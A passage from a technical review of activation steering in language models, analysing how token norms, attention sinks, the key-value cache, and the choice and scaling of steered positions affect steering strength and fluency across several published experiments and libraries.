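Activations themselves don't necessarily shrink at this rate. In Peng and colleagues' formula, averaging does not reduce the component a that all value vectors share. If a is 0.6 and the weights are equal, the length of the attention output falls from 1 at the first token to 0.61 at the 64th, and never falls below 0.60. Other components also add to the stream, including the MLPs. The MLPs receive normalized inputs, so a shorter attention output need not make their contributions shorter.

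Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, provides some evidence that the norm of the residual stream stays stable across token positions. Xiang gave trained Pythia and Qwen models many different continuations of the same prompt and measured how widely the residual streams differed between continuations. This spread stayed essentially constant up to about 1,000 tokens in Pythia and 2,000 in Qwen. That is hard to reconcile with the whole stream shrinking, although the norm could still change if the average activation did.

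If norms did fall over a long text, α/r would rise and a fixed vector would turn later tokens' activations further. Shrinking attention outputs are therefore a poor explanation for steering that fades. For steering at position 50,000, it would be better to measure the norms there, which takes one forward pass.

### The same coefficient at different positions

With α = 8, the typical norms implied by Ruscio and colleagues' measurements give these relative strengths. The last column is the angle by which the vector turns an activation initially perpendicular to it.

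| Token | Norm r | Relative strength, α/r | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, first | 593 | 0.013 | 0.8° |
| Llama-3.2-3B, typical | 42 | 0.19 | 11° |
| Mistral-7B, first | 265 | 0.03 | 1.7° |
| Mistral-7B, typical | 19 | 0.42 | 23° |

Adding a fixed vector barely changes the first token's activation. Steering that token as strongly, relative to its norm, as an ordinary token would take a coefficient of about 112, which would overwhelm the activations of the other tokens. Including position 0 should therefore make little direct difference in these models, at least at the layers where the norm is this large.

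A fixed steering vector has nearly the same relative strength across generated tokens. Suppose α gives a relative strength of 0.20 at a token of average norm. At 75% depth, the relative strength for tokens within one standard deviation of the average norm then ranges from 0.18 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.18 to 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 0.17 to 0.25 in Gemma-2-9B-it. Differences in the starting score can matter much more than this variation, as they did for the invented tokens with a norm of 40. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the norm of the last prompt token varies least after the final layer, so before steering at a layer earlier than 75% depth, it is worth checking whether the norms of generated tokens are as even there.

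So for most of the instruction-tuned models, variation in activation norms can explain little of any change in steering strength over the course of an answer.

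## How a steered position affects later positions through attention

Relative strength measures only the vector added at the token itself. Through the key-value cache, a token also receives part of the change made at earlier steered tokens. This contribution can grow or shrink along a text even when α and the norms stay constant.

### What the cache carries forward

Suppose an experimenter adds αs to the residual stream after layer 15 of a 32-layer model. The cached keys and values at a steered position change only above layer 15. For a given text, a later token's residual stream therefore has exactly the same norm and concept score just before αs is added as it would without any earlier steering. If either quantity drifts along a steered answer, the words the model has written caused the drift. Each time attention carries the influence of steering from one token to another, it uses at least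 one of the remaining layers, so the influence can't compound without limit.

How much steered tokens affect later positions through attention depends on how much attention they get. If a prompt of 100 unsteered tokens is followed by a steered answer, and a head spreads its attention evenly, the steered tokens get 9% of the attention after 10 generated tokens, 50% after 100 and 90% after 900, so their effect builds up. If the experimenter steers only the last prompt token, its share falls from 1% to 0.1% over the same 900 tokens, and its effect fades.

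Real heads spread their attention far less evenly. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found in *Don't Lose Focus* that in contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically account for 80% of a head's attention. The effect on later positions therefore depends heavily on whether those few tokens are steered. Attention sinks reduce this effect because they draw weight to a position that a fixed vector has barely changed.

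Attention multiplies the change from a steered position by two learned matrices before adding it to a later position, so the change that arrives may not point along s. It can reinforce the steering applied directly at the later position, oppose it or have an unrelated effect.

Changing only the cached values can steer a model. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) used a "good" cache and a "bad" cache to shift only the values in a fresh cache. This steered both models tested without making their output incoherent. The middle third of the layers produced the whole effect in Qwen and 92% of it in Llama. Keys are harder to edit this way because these models rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position, and adding keys from different positions produces garbage. Steering the residual stream avoids this problem because the model then computes the new key and rotates it correctly.

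### Replacing many steered positions with one

Zhu and Zhu asked when strong steering at one position has the same effect on a later token as weak steering at many. The experimenter either adds λs at every position in a set S or adds βs at a single position j in that set. Let wᵢ be the share of attention that the later token gives to position i before any steering. If these shares stayed fixed, each steered position would shift the head's output by its share times the change in its value. The two total shifts would be

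λ (Σ wᵢ) W_V s (summing over S) and β wⱼ W_V s

where W_V is the matrix that turns an activation into a value. They are equal when

β* = λ · (Σ wᵢ) / wⱼ

For k positions with equal attention, β* is kλ. When attention is unequal, the number of positions does not determine the coefficient. For example, if S has two positions with attention shares of 1/4 and 3/4, steering only the first requires a coefficient of 4λ, while steering only the second requires 4λ/3.

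Steering changes the keys too, so the shares do move. Let η = ⟨q, W_K s⟩/√d_k, where q is the later token's query, W_K is the matrix for keys and d_k is their length. This is how much adding s once raises the attention score of a steered position. A coefficient β multiplies that position's weight, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, by e^(βη). The resulting share is a logistic function of βη, and the slope of that function never exceeds 1/4. From this, Zhu and Zhu proved that at β = β* the two outputs differ by at most

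(|η|/4) · [D(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²) ‖W_V s‖]

where D is the largest distance between any two of the original values. If η is zero, the match is exact. Otherwise the bound grows with β², so it is much looser when the chosen position gets little attention. In the example with two positions, λ² + β² is 17λ² for the first position and only 2.8λ² for the second.

They tested the formula in OLMo 3 7B on 100 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful prompts, using steering at 128 positions with λ = 0.1 as the reference. Among the single-token strengths they tried, β* gave the smallest average difference in attention output. This supports the formula as a guide to the best match, but the best match could still be a rough one. The formula also covers one head and one query at a time. Another head, or the same head 50 tokens later, distributes its attention differently and needs a different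 β*. Nor does matching the attention output identify the best strength for behaviour, since it may also reproduce the damage that full steering does to other abilities. (In their behavioural tests, steering only the first few positions often kept much of the effect.)

A related theorem in the same paper shows that one steered token can stand in for an extra word in the prompt. The steering must give the token the combined attention weight of itself and the missing word, and a value equal to the weighted average of their values. Under a mild condition on the head's matrices, some vector does both, and the head's output is then the same as with the longer prompt. The vector is chosen for one query, and the error can grow as the query changes. Still, it is useful to think of later tokens as attending to a steered token in the cache much as they attend to text, and their attention to it may fade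 in the same way.

### Where the norm enters

Both results leave out normalization and position encoding. The normalization before the attention part divides each position's added vector by roughly that position's norm, as it does for the token's own later computation. For small pushes and activations that start perpendicular to s, position i then contributes in proportion to wᵢλ/rᵢ instead of wᵢλ, and the matching coefficient becomes

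β* = λ · (rⱼ / wⱼ) · Σ (wᵢ / rᵢ)

This reduces to Zhu and Zhu's formula when all norms are equal, but unequal norms can change the answer a lot. Suppose the position with a share of 1/4 has an ordinary norm of 40, and the position with a share of 3/4 is a sink with a norm of 560. Steering only the ordinary token then takes 1.2λ instead of 4λ, because the sink was contributing little despite its large share. Steering only the sink takes 5.7λ instead of 1.3λ.

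Normalization also limits how many weakly steered positions a single strongly steered one can replace. If the weakly steered positions each reach a concept score of about 0.1, then with equal attention the strongly steered position can supply at most about ten times as much as one of them, because its score saturates at 1. Zhu and Zhu generally give strengths as multiples of the average activation norm. If they did so in the test with 128 positions, equal attention would require a β* of 12.8 average norms, at which the steered token is almost completely saturated. The formula can only hold there if the chosen token gets much more attention than the others.

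### How much steering different positions tolerate

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, needed to know how far they could raise the coefficient for different sets of positions. They looked for the smallest factor at which most outputs began to break down, so these are limits and not recommended settings:

| Steered positions | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
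|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

The factors multiply a difference of means that was not rescaled to length 1, so comparing rows is more informative than comparing models.

Steering the whole prompt breaks the output at a much smaller factor than steering only the last prompt token does. The factor is a tenth as large in Gemma and a sixteenth as large in Llama. Zhu and Zhu's formula predicts such a gap. If the damage depended only on the total change a later token receives, the last prompt token would have to receive about a tenth of the attention that goes to the prompt in Gemma and about a sixteenth in Llama, which is plausible for short instructions.

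The formula fits the third row less well. Steering every output token covers up to 32 positions, the limit Gao and colleagues set on answer length, yet it tolerates the same factor as steering one token. This may be partly because few tokens have been steered early in a short answer. The prompt's keys and values also remain intact, so every new token can still retrieve the question. However, 32-token answers are too short to show what happens once steered tokens greatly outnumber prompt tokens.

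### Steering over long texts

Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to put its whole response in double quotation marks while it looked for a fact hidden in a prompt of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Among the methods they compared, DISCO-Q adds a vector to the queries in every attention head, and Comm Steer adds one to the input of the attention block. Their own method, SKOP, starts from the same query vectors as DISCO-Q but removes certain components in the heads most at risk.

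| Method | Uses quotation marks, 1K tokens | 4K | 16K | Finds the fact, 1K tokens | 4K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO-Q | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Comm Steer | 89.6% | 74.9% | 65.8% | 98.3% | 79.9% | 55.7% |
| SKOP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |

The steering fades here, and Luo and colleagues point to a shift in attention as the cause. A vector added to the query changes each earlier token's score by an amount that depends on that token's key. Raising all scores equally would have no effect, but raising some more than others moves attention from the few relevant tokens to the many irrelevant ones. Uneven norms in the residual stream are an unlikely cause, because both vectors are added after normalization has brought every activation to about the same length.

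The same shift in attention scores takes more attention away from important tokens in a longer text. Imagine that the important tokens together have 99 times the weight of 1,000 unimportant ones, and that steering lowers the important tokens' scores by 2 relative to the rest. Their share of attention falls from 99% to 93%. With 16,000 unimportant tokens and the same steering vector, it falls from 86% to 46%. SKOP removes the components that cause this shift in the riskiest heads. With SKOP, the use of quotation marks drops by 13 percentage points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, compared with 52 with DISCO-Q. This is fairly good evidence that the shift causes much of the fading, at least for one model and one formatting task.

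*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a test over long conversations. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts, such as islands and geographical locations, in 30 conversations per method. Each had 20 turns with replies of up to 300 tokens, and the cache kept the steered keys and values from earlier turns. A judge model rated whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table gives averages over the first three and last three turns:

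| Method | Expresses the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Contrastive covariance direction | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt, no steering | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Neither | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

The fall from 36% to 10% came from a collapse in fluency, as replies got stuck in repetition. The concept still appeared about as often at the end as at the start, so the steering hadn't worn off. The length of the conversation can't explain the repetition alone, because the unsteered model stayed fluent. Only the system prompt's effect on the content weakened, perhaps because later tokens attended to it less.

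Uneven norms can't explain the collapse either. According to the paper's appendix, both steering methods in the table multiply the coefficient by each token's own norm, so they already use proportional addition. Keeping the relative strength constant did not keep the text fluent. The two methods share code and differ only in the direction they add and in the strength chosen for it, based on first-turn results. Text steered with the difference of means was only 65% fluent in the opening turns, so that method was already close to breaking down.

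*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) found no decline in the effect of steering over long chains of reasoning. The method steers Qwen3-1.7B away from expressing doubt about its own work, as in paragraphs that begin with "Wait". It adds a vector as long as the activation, but only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3–5% of tokens. In a test on 120 mostly easy maths questions, between 39% and 47% of the unsteered model's paragraphs expressed doubt from the sixth paragraph onwards. With steering, the share never exceeded 0.5% in any group of paragraphs up to the 50th. A random vector of the same length, added at the same places, left the rates close to those of the unsteered model, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction and not just on the disturbance from adding it.

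Vitenko's count includes only English expressions of doubt. On competition problems, the same model steered at the same strength switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers, so some of the missing doubt may have been expressed in Chinese. This is probably less of a problem in this test because the questions were much easier.

To measure the cache's effect directly, Vitenko replayed 789 steered answers, 1.93 million tokens in all, through the model with and without steering. The probability of the token right after a steered paragraph break changed by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect the other tokens, about 99% of the total, only through the cache. Their median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the factors lay between 0.8 and 1.2, so the cached changes had almost no effect on the rest of the text. Steering persisted to the 50th paragraph because the vector was added again at each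 new paragraph break, just before the point where doubt would appear.

### Why the results differ

These studies measured different things, and only Luo and colleagues saw the intended effect fade. They lengthened the prompt, while the other two studies lengthened the text the model wrote under steering. Their result is therefore weak evidence about whether steering weakens over the course of an answer.

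The difference between the conversations and the chains of reasoning is more puzzling, since both used proportional addition in Qwen3 models. One possible explanation is the number of steered positions. With relative strength 1, a token that starts at a score of 0 ends at 0.71. If such tokens make up 4% of the context and a head attends evenly, the average score of what it receives rises by about 0.03. Steering every generated token at a relative strength of 0.3, a moderate value chosen for illustration, would raise it by about 0.27. Vitenko suggests the same explanation for why the edits do not accumulate, and cites *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) as a contrasting case in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns.

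The number of steered positions can't fully explain a decline that continues over 20 turns, though. With a 20-token question and a 300-token reply, steered tokens already make up 94% of the context at the end of the first turn, and later turns hardly raise this share. If the cached changes alone caused the damage, it should mostly appear early and then level off.

The effect of the generated text has no such limit. Once a steered model starts to repeat itself, the repetition becomes part of the context and makes further repetition more likely, even if the cached changes stay the same size. This probably explains much of the later collapse, and a less disruptive direction or a lower strength would make the model less likely to start repeating itself. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of altered activations from that of the generated text. Vitenko's replay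 separates them, but only for sparse steering.

The conversations need a similar test. An experimenter could stop steering after the tenth turn and continue the conversation twice, once with the steered cache and once with a cache recomputed from the same text without steering. If the replies became fluent only with the recomputed cache, the stored keys and values would be the cause of the repetition. If the replies stayed repetitive with both caches, the cause would be the text already in the context, and changing the coefficient at later tokens would not remove it.

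## Scaling the added vector to each token's norm

The most direct correction for uneven norms is to add a longer vector to a longer activation. Proportional addition multiplies the steering direction by a chosen fraction κ of each token's own norm:

h' = h + κrs

The relative strength α/r is then κ at every token, and the earlier formula for the concept score becomes

γ = (c + κ) / √(1 + 2cκ + κ²)

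The score now depends only on κ and the token's starting score, c. The token's new norm is r√(1 + 2cκ + κ²), so tokens with the same starting score lengthen by the same percentage.

For a token that starts at c = 0, κ = 0.2 gives a score of 0.196, turns the activation by 11.3° and makes it 2% longer. With κ = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation. The score is then 0.71, and the activation turns by 45° and becomes 41% longer. The sum of two vectors of equal length bisects the angle between them, so at κ = 1 every token ends at half its original angle from s.

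Reporting κ also makes results easier to compare. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* searches κ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which turns tokens that start at c = 0 by up to 45°. Vitenko uses κ = 1 at a layer where the average activation norm is about 900. As a raw coefficient, 900 would seem far too large next to the values of 5 to 25 that worked for Llama in the study of verb tense.

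### Three practices called normalizing

People also describe two other operations as normalizing the steering vector, and neither of them removes the effect of position.

The first method sets one coefficient per layer, α = κr̄, where r̄ is the average norm at that layer and κ is a chosen fraction. Zhu and Zhu mostly express steering strengths this way. This helps when moving a setting between layers or models, whose typical norms can differ several-fold. But every token at the layer still receives the same vector, so the vector's strength relative to a token of norm r is κr̄/r, which varies with position exactly as before.

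The second adds a fixed vector and then rescales the result to the activation's original length:

h' = r (h + αs) / ‖h + αs‖

Rescaling a vector doesn't change its direction, so restoring the norm gives the same concept score as fixed addition, and that score still depends on r, as Aparin and Gaintseva point out. The next layer normalizes its input, so it receives the same vector whether or not the norm is restored first.

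The norms measured in Llama-3.2-3B, 593 for the first token and about 42 for a typical one, show the difference. In a prompt of 200 tokens with these norms, the average is about 45. Setting κ = 0.2 then gives the following, for tokens that start at c = 0:

| Practice | Length added, typical token | Length added, first token | Turn, typical token | Turn, first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the layer's average norm | 9 | 9 | 12° | 0.9° |
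| The same, then restoring the norm | 9 | 9 | 12° | 0.9° |
| Fraction of the token's own norm | 8.4 | 119 | 11° | 11° |

In *Great work!*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, jukofyork proposed restoring the norm because it "acts more like a rotation" and should reduce the risk of inflating activations until the model writes gibberish. The developer who received the suggestion implemented it and reported that it seemed to work, but had not run any comparisons. The operation is a rotation, but the angle differs at each token.

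jukofyork's main concern was combining several steering vectors, some of them strongly correlated. Restoring the norm helps less here than one might expect. Take an activation of norm 40 that starts perpendicular to two unit directions, and add each direction with a coefficient of 8. If the directions are at right angles to each other, the activation turns by 16°. If their cosine is 0.8, it turns by 21°, because the two additions largely reinforce each other. Rescaling afterwards leaves both angles as they were.

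Restoring the norm does change how the stream responds to later additions. Suppose a vector of length 8 lengthens an activation of norm 10 to 12.8. If a later layer then writes a vector of length 10 at right angles to the result, it turns the stream by 38°. Restoring the norm to 10 before that write would increase the turn to 45°. Restoration therefore makes the steered state, including the part that came from the prompt, somewhat easier for later layers to overwrite.

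The effect of proportional addition compounds when someone steers several layers in a row, because each addition lengthens the activation and the next vector is scaled to that greater length. If we ignore what the layers themselves add, four rounds at κ = 1 multiply the norm of a token that starts orthogonal to s (c = 0) by about 10, whereas four additions of the original length would multiply it by 4.1. At κ = 0.2 the factors are 1.32 and 1.28, so compounding makes little difference. Restoring the norm after each round prevents this growth, but the token still turns toward s and is within 6° of it after four rounds at κ = 1, the same as without restoring the norm.

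### What public code does

Steering libraries often have a "normalize" option, which usually restores each token's norm after the vector is added. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_control_reading_vec* (Floyed, 2024) adapts the public code for representation engineering, which reads and controls concepts through directions in activation space. It measures each token's norm, adds the vector, and, if `normalize` is on, rescales the result to the original norm. The option is off by default, so the default is plain fixed addition.

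The same code offers a `piecewise_linear` operator, which adds the vector to tokens that already point towards it (a positive score) and subtracts it from tokens that point away (a negative score). Two tokens with scores of 0.01 and −0.01 then move in opposite directions, so this operator widens differences in the starting score.

repeng, a well-known library by Theia Vogel, seems to follow a similar pattern. repeng's *Instructions for Agents*, a guide in a fork of the library, describes addition as the default operator and a `normalize=True` setting that maintains the activation's magnitude. On Neuronpedia, a website for exploring and steering models, the default method adds the vector multiplied by a chosen strength. An uploaded vector comes with a single default strength, such as 44 for an example about dinosaurs in a small Gemma 2 model.

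A newer library, saklas, combines two of these operations. According to the README that Ecosyste.ms' *saklas* (2026) reproduces, the library sets the length of each layer's vector according to that layer's share of the effect, so that a given setting has roughly the same strength in different models. It then adds the vector at every layer and restores the activation's original norm each time. The README describes the output as coherent at settings of 0.3 to 0.6 and as gibberish at 0.8 to 1.0. Unlike κ, these settings multiply a vector whose length the library fixes in advance, so the same setting still turns a long activation less than a short one.

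None of these descriptions includes multiplying by the token's own norm. Anyone who wants proportional addition should probably write that step explicitly and not rely on a setting called "normalize".

### Rotating every token by the same angle

Proportional addition removes the norm from the result but leaves the starting score. The turn it produces is largest near right angles when κ is small, and it shrinks as a token approaches s. Aparin and Gaintseva define an alternative that keeps the turn itself constant. Let θ = arccos c be the angle between the activation and s, and let Δ be the chosen step. The new angle is

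θ' = max(θ − Δ, 0)

and the steered activation is

h' = r (cos θ' s + sin θ' v)

where v is, as before, the unit vector perpendicular to s in the activation's own plane. This fixed-angle step keeps the norm, and every token moves Δ closer to s unless it reaches s first. (It differs from a method called Angular Steering, which, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* describes it, rotates all activations inside one fixed plane.)

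Because Δ is an angle, the step needs no adjustment for a model's typical norm. Aparin and Gaintseva found that calibrating Δ depended much less on the model than calibrating α. Proportional addition should share this advantage, though it was not among the six methods they compared.

The two methods treat differences in the starting score quite differently once the push is large:

| Score before, c | After κ = 0.2 | After κ = 1 | After a 45° step |
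|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

At κ = 1, proportional addition halves every token's angle to s and so also halves the gaps between those angles. The fixed-angle step preserves the gaps until a token reaches s. A token that starts at 0.6 is 53° from s, and a 45° step leaves it only 8° away. To get the same result by addition, one would have to add a vector of relative strength

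κ = sin Δ / sin(θ − Δ)

which is 5 in this case. The token that starts at 0.9 is closer to s than 45°, so the step moves it exactly onto s and erases everything else the activation contained. The same happens to any token with a starting score above 0.71.

Such high starting scores are probably uncommon at the first steered layer. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a score of about 0.016 with any given activation, and although steering directions aren't random, 0.71 is far higher. Steering several layers makes the problem more likely, since each layer starts from the score left by the previous one. Two 45° steps take a token from c = 0 to s, whereas two proportional additions at κ = 1 leave it 22.5° away.

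Differences in starting score lead to uneven results in real activations too. When Aparin and Gaintseva set each method to the same average score and recorded the score at every token, the fixed-angle step still produced a wide spread. Its result depends only on c and Δ, so the spread must have come from differences in c. The dependence on c also limits how well either method can correct drift along a text. If a steered model has been writing about weddings for two hundred tokens, the next token may well start closer to the wedding direction than the first one did. With κ or Δ held constant, its score after steering will then be higher too.

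### The risk at attention sinks

In most instruction-tuned models, the norms of generated tokens vary by only 11% to 16%, so proportional addition gives them nearly the same vectors as a well-chosen constant would. The two methods differ most at the first token of the prompt, where proportional addition is also most likely to cause problems. In Llama-3.2-3B, fixed addition with α = 8 turned that token by 0.8°, while proportional addition at κ = 0.2 adds a vector of length 119 and turns it by 11°, as much as any other token.

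Changing the direction of a sink token's activation can alter both its key, which is normally almost the same in every text, and its value, which is normally close to zero.

To see the effect on the key, suppose a head gives the first token an attention score of 8 and 100 other tokens a score of 0. The first token then gets 97% of the attention. Steering it with κ = 1 shrinks the part of its normalized activation that produced the score by a factor of 0.71. If s has no effect on the score itself and the other scores stay put, the first token's score falls to 5.7 and its share to 74%. The head now spreads 26% of its attention over tokens it would otherwise have mostly ignored. At κ = 0.2 the share is still 96%, so moderate steering might do little damage by this route. (A model that normalizes its keys separately would respond differently.)

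The change to the sink's value vector could be a problem even at moderate strength, because later tokens attend to the sink so heavily. In the earlier example, an ordinary token with a norm of 40 gets 1/4 of a later token's attention, and a sink with a norm of 560 gets 3/4. The sink supplies about 18% of the change that reaches the later token under fixed addition and 75% under proportional addition. A head whose attention to the sink previously had almost no effect would now add a steering contribution at every later position. This may strengthen the intended behaviour, but it also affects heads and tokens where steering serves no purpose.

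A sink's norm is also a poor measure of how much ordinary content it holds. Suppose a sink has a norm of 560, nearly all of it from one enormous entry, and its other entries have a norm of 40. Proportional addition at κ = 0.2 then adds a vector of length 112. If s lies among the other entries, the added vector is nearly three times as long as the vector those entries already form. This would matter most at periods and newlines with huge norms, because they may carry information that later tokens need.

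A direct test would rotate only the sink token's activation. Existing results offer indirect evidence. The formula in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* applies to the first token as well, and 98% of early replies were fluent with the best direction. If the researchers steered the prompt as well as the reply, the model can still write fluently with a rotated sink, at least at the strengths they chose.

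Aparin and Gaintseva found that, at high strength, the fixed-angle step damaged the model's predictions much more than fixed addition followed by restoring the norm. Both methods keep the norm, but only the fixed-angle step turns a sink by the full angle. If their test on ordinary text included the first token, part of the damage could have come from there. It could equally have come from tokens with high starting scores ending up at s. Repeating the comparison with the first token left unsteered would help separate the two explanations.

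Steering implementations do not consistently exclude sinks. Floyed's code masks only the padding in front of shorter prompts, and its mask starts at position 0, so it steers the start marker too. saklas steers every token by default, although users can restrict it to the response. Neuronpedia has a box labelled "Steer Special Tokens", which covers markers such as the one at the start of a text. These choices matter little with fixed addition, but if someone made the addition in such code proportional to each token's norm and kept the mask, it would rotate the sink by the full angle.

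Skipping position 0 avoids the most predictable case of a huge norm. Alternatively, capping the norm used in the formula, for instance at twice the layer's median, would also cover delimiters with huge norms wherever they appear. In Llama-3.2-3B at κ = 0.2, this cap would reduce the norm of the vector added to the first token from 119 to about 17, and the resulting turn from 11° to 1.6°. Typical tokens would still receive a vector scaled to their full norm.

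## Adding the vector only at chosen positions

Another approach is to keep the coefficient fixed and choose where to add the vector. Skipping position 0 is the simplest version. If the chosen tokens have similar norms, the vector has about the same relative strength at each of them. In most of the instruction-tuned models measured, this works for generated tokens and for the last prompt token. In Gemma-2-9B-it, however, the norm of the last prompt token varies so much that an α meant to give a relative strength of 0.20 gives between 0.13 and 0.42 for norms within one standard deviation of the average.

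The choice of positions also changes how many tokens receive the vector. With a 100-token prompt and a 400-token answer, steering every token means 500 edits, steering only the answer means 400, and steering only the last prompt token means one. Switching from every token to only the last prompt token removes nearly all the variation in norms and 99.8% of the edits at once, so any change in behaviour could come from either.

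Leaving out only the first token would best separate the effect of token norm from the effect of the number of edits, because it removes the most extreme norm but only one edit. With fixed addition, leaving it out should hardly matter, since the vector barely changes that token's direction. None of the experiments below tests this choice on its own. Most vary the number or timing of edits among tokens whose norms are probably fairly similar.

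### Prompt tokens, generated tokens and verbs

*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B towards a chosen tense or aspect (whether an action is finished, ongoing and so on). In the main experiment, the researchers added the vector to the newest token at every step. When the models could write any sentence, 94% of Llama's and 96% of Qwen's outputs were well formed and had the target tense. When the models had to repeat a given sentence or convert its tense, success rates were only 18% to 73% at the best settings. Steering also tended to change the topic. For example, "The sun is shining brightly in the sky" became a sentence about the sun shining on the day of a wedding.

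The researchers then varied the position, using two tenses and three examples for each of the two harder tasks. In this example, Llama had to repeat "It is snowing." while they steered it towards the past tense:

| Where they added the vector | Llama's output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| Final token of the prompt | It is snowing. |
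| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. |
| Final tokens during generation | It was a day… |

A transformer uses the activation at one token to predict the next, so the model chooses between "is" and "was" while it processes "It", and steering at "is" comes one step too late. In the prompt, several tokens hold information about the verb, and later tokens can still retrieve the original tense from any unsteered one. Steering the prompt never worked for tense conversion, whereas steering during generation worked for both tasks.

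This is a small qualitative test, but timing explains its result without any appeal to norms. The verb and the token before it are both ordinary tokens, and a modest difference in the vector's relative strength between them would hardly turn success into no effect at all.

### Steering the first one or five tokens

Zhu and Zhu tested prefix steering, a version of Panickssery and colleagues' idea of steering fewer positions. It starts at the last prompt token and stops after a fixed number of tokens. A one-token prefix steers only the last prompt token, and a five-token prefix also steers the first four generated tokens.

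They compared both with steering throughout in Qwen3 (1.7B and 14B) and OLMo 3 (7B and 32B). Three of the five tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing with positive sentiment and being polite, in answers of up to 512 tokens. In the other two, the model had to give the final answer to a maths problem in a particular format, either inside a LaTeX box or in plain text, after up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning. They measured damage by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, or on the maths problems themselves.

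For each method, they used 50 separate examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy. Steering throughout and prefix steering had to use the same layer but could use different strengths.

Steering only a short prefix often retained much of the control achieved by steering throughout, and it generally preserved more accuracy. In OLMo 3 7B, lengthening the prefix modestly increased refusals but reduced accuracy further. Stronger steering partly made up for a shorter prefix. Increasing the strength when steering throughout added little safety and did substantial damage. Steering throughout still gave the strongest control in some settings, so steering only a prefix is mainly attractive when accuracy matters.

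It is easy to see why steering one token is enough for refusals. After Zhu and Zhu steered the last prompt token, the model began one answer with "Sorry" and kept refusing without further steering. The formatting results are more surprising, because the model has to produce the format long after the steering stops. Prompting worked better than steering for boxed answers but worse for plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so a request for plain text has to override that tendency.

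In the tense study's repetition example, steering the final prompt token had no effect, which seems to conflict with these results. This may be because the two behaviors are decided at different points in the output. The first word of an answer can determine whether the model refuses, but the tense of "It is snowing" depends on the second word, and the examples in the prompt make the model more likely to copy the original.

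Uneven relative strength, caused by differences in token norm, is unlikely to explain why steering only a short prefix does less damage than steering throughout. Zhu and Zhu repeated the comparison with COAST, which moves every steered token to the same concept score regardless of its norm, and short prefixes generally kept their advantage. The obvious alternative explanation is that steering throughout edits more tokens.

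Two features of the design may exaggerate the advantage, though. Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths for the additive method: 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average norm. An activation at right angles to the steering direction turns by about 6° at a strength of 0.1 and 45° at 1. The best strength for steering hundreds of tokens could easily lie between these two, where the search would miss it. They also computed each direction from activations at the last prompt token. Steering a one-token prefix adds the vector exactly where they measured it, while steering throughout also adds it in the middle of a derivation, where it may fit less well.

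### Letting the coefficient decay

Instead of stopping abruptly, an experimenter can shrink the coefficient as the answer proceeds. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used the schedule

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ

where t counts generated tokens from 0, and ω and k control how fast the coefficient falls. Xie took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active directions, each of which ideally stands for one concept. After each addition, Xie restored the activation's original norm.

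With a constant coefficient of 600, Gemma 2 2B produced "Since Since Since…". A constant coefficient of 200 kept some accuracy on maths problems but still did worse than the decaying schedule. In tests of different decay rates, with α = 400 and ω = 0.5, slow decay (k = 1 or 2) gave worse results than k = 3 or 4.

At k = 3, the version that worked, the coefficients for the first five tokens are 400, 119, 50, 26 and 15. The infinite series adds up to only 1.6 times the first coefficient, so this schedule is one very strong edit with a short tail, close to a one-token prefix. With k = 1, the first 100 tokens would receive 8.4 times the first coefficient in total.

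Xie's accuracy figures on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, suggest what that one edit does. They count a correct answer anywhere in the output:

| Condition | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Decaying steering | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| One extra word in the prompt, no steering | 18.4% | 51.6% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

Adding one word to the prompt, "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one, worked almost as well as steering. The vector may therefore do little more than determine the opening word, after which the model reasons without further steering. Differences in norm explain little of the fall in the coefficient, which drops by a factor of eight within two tokens, far more than norms usually vary between generated tokens.

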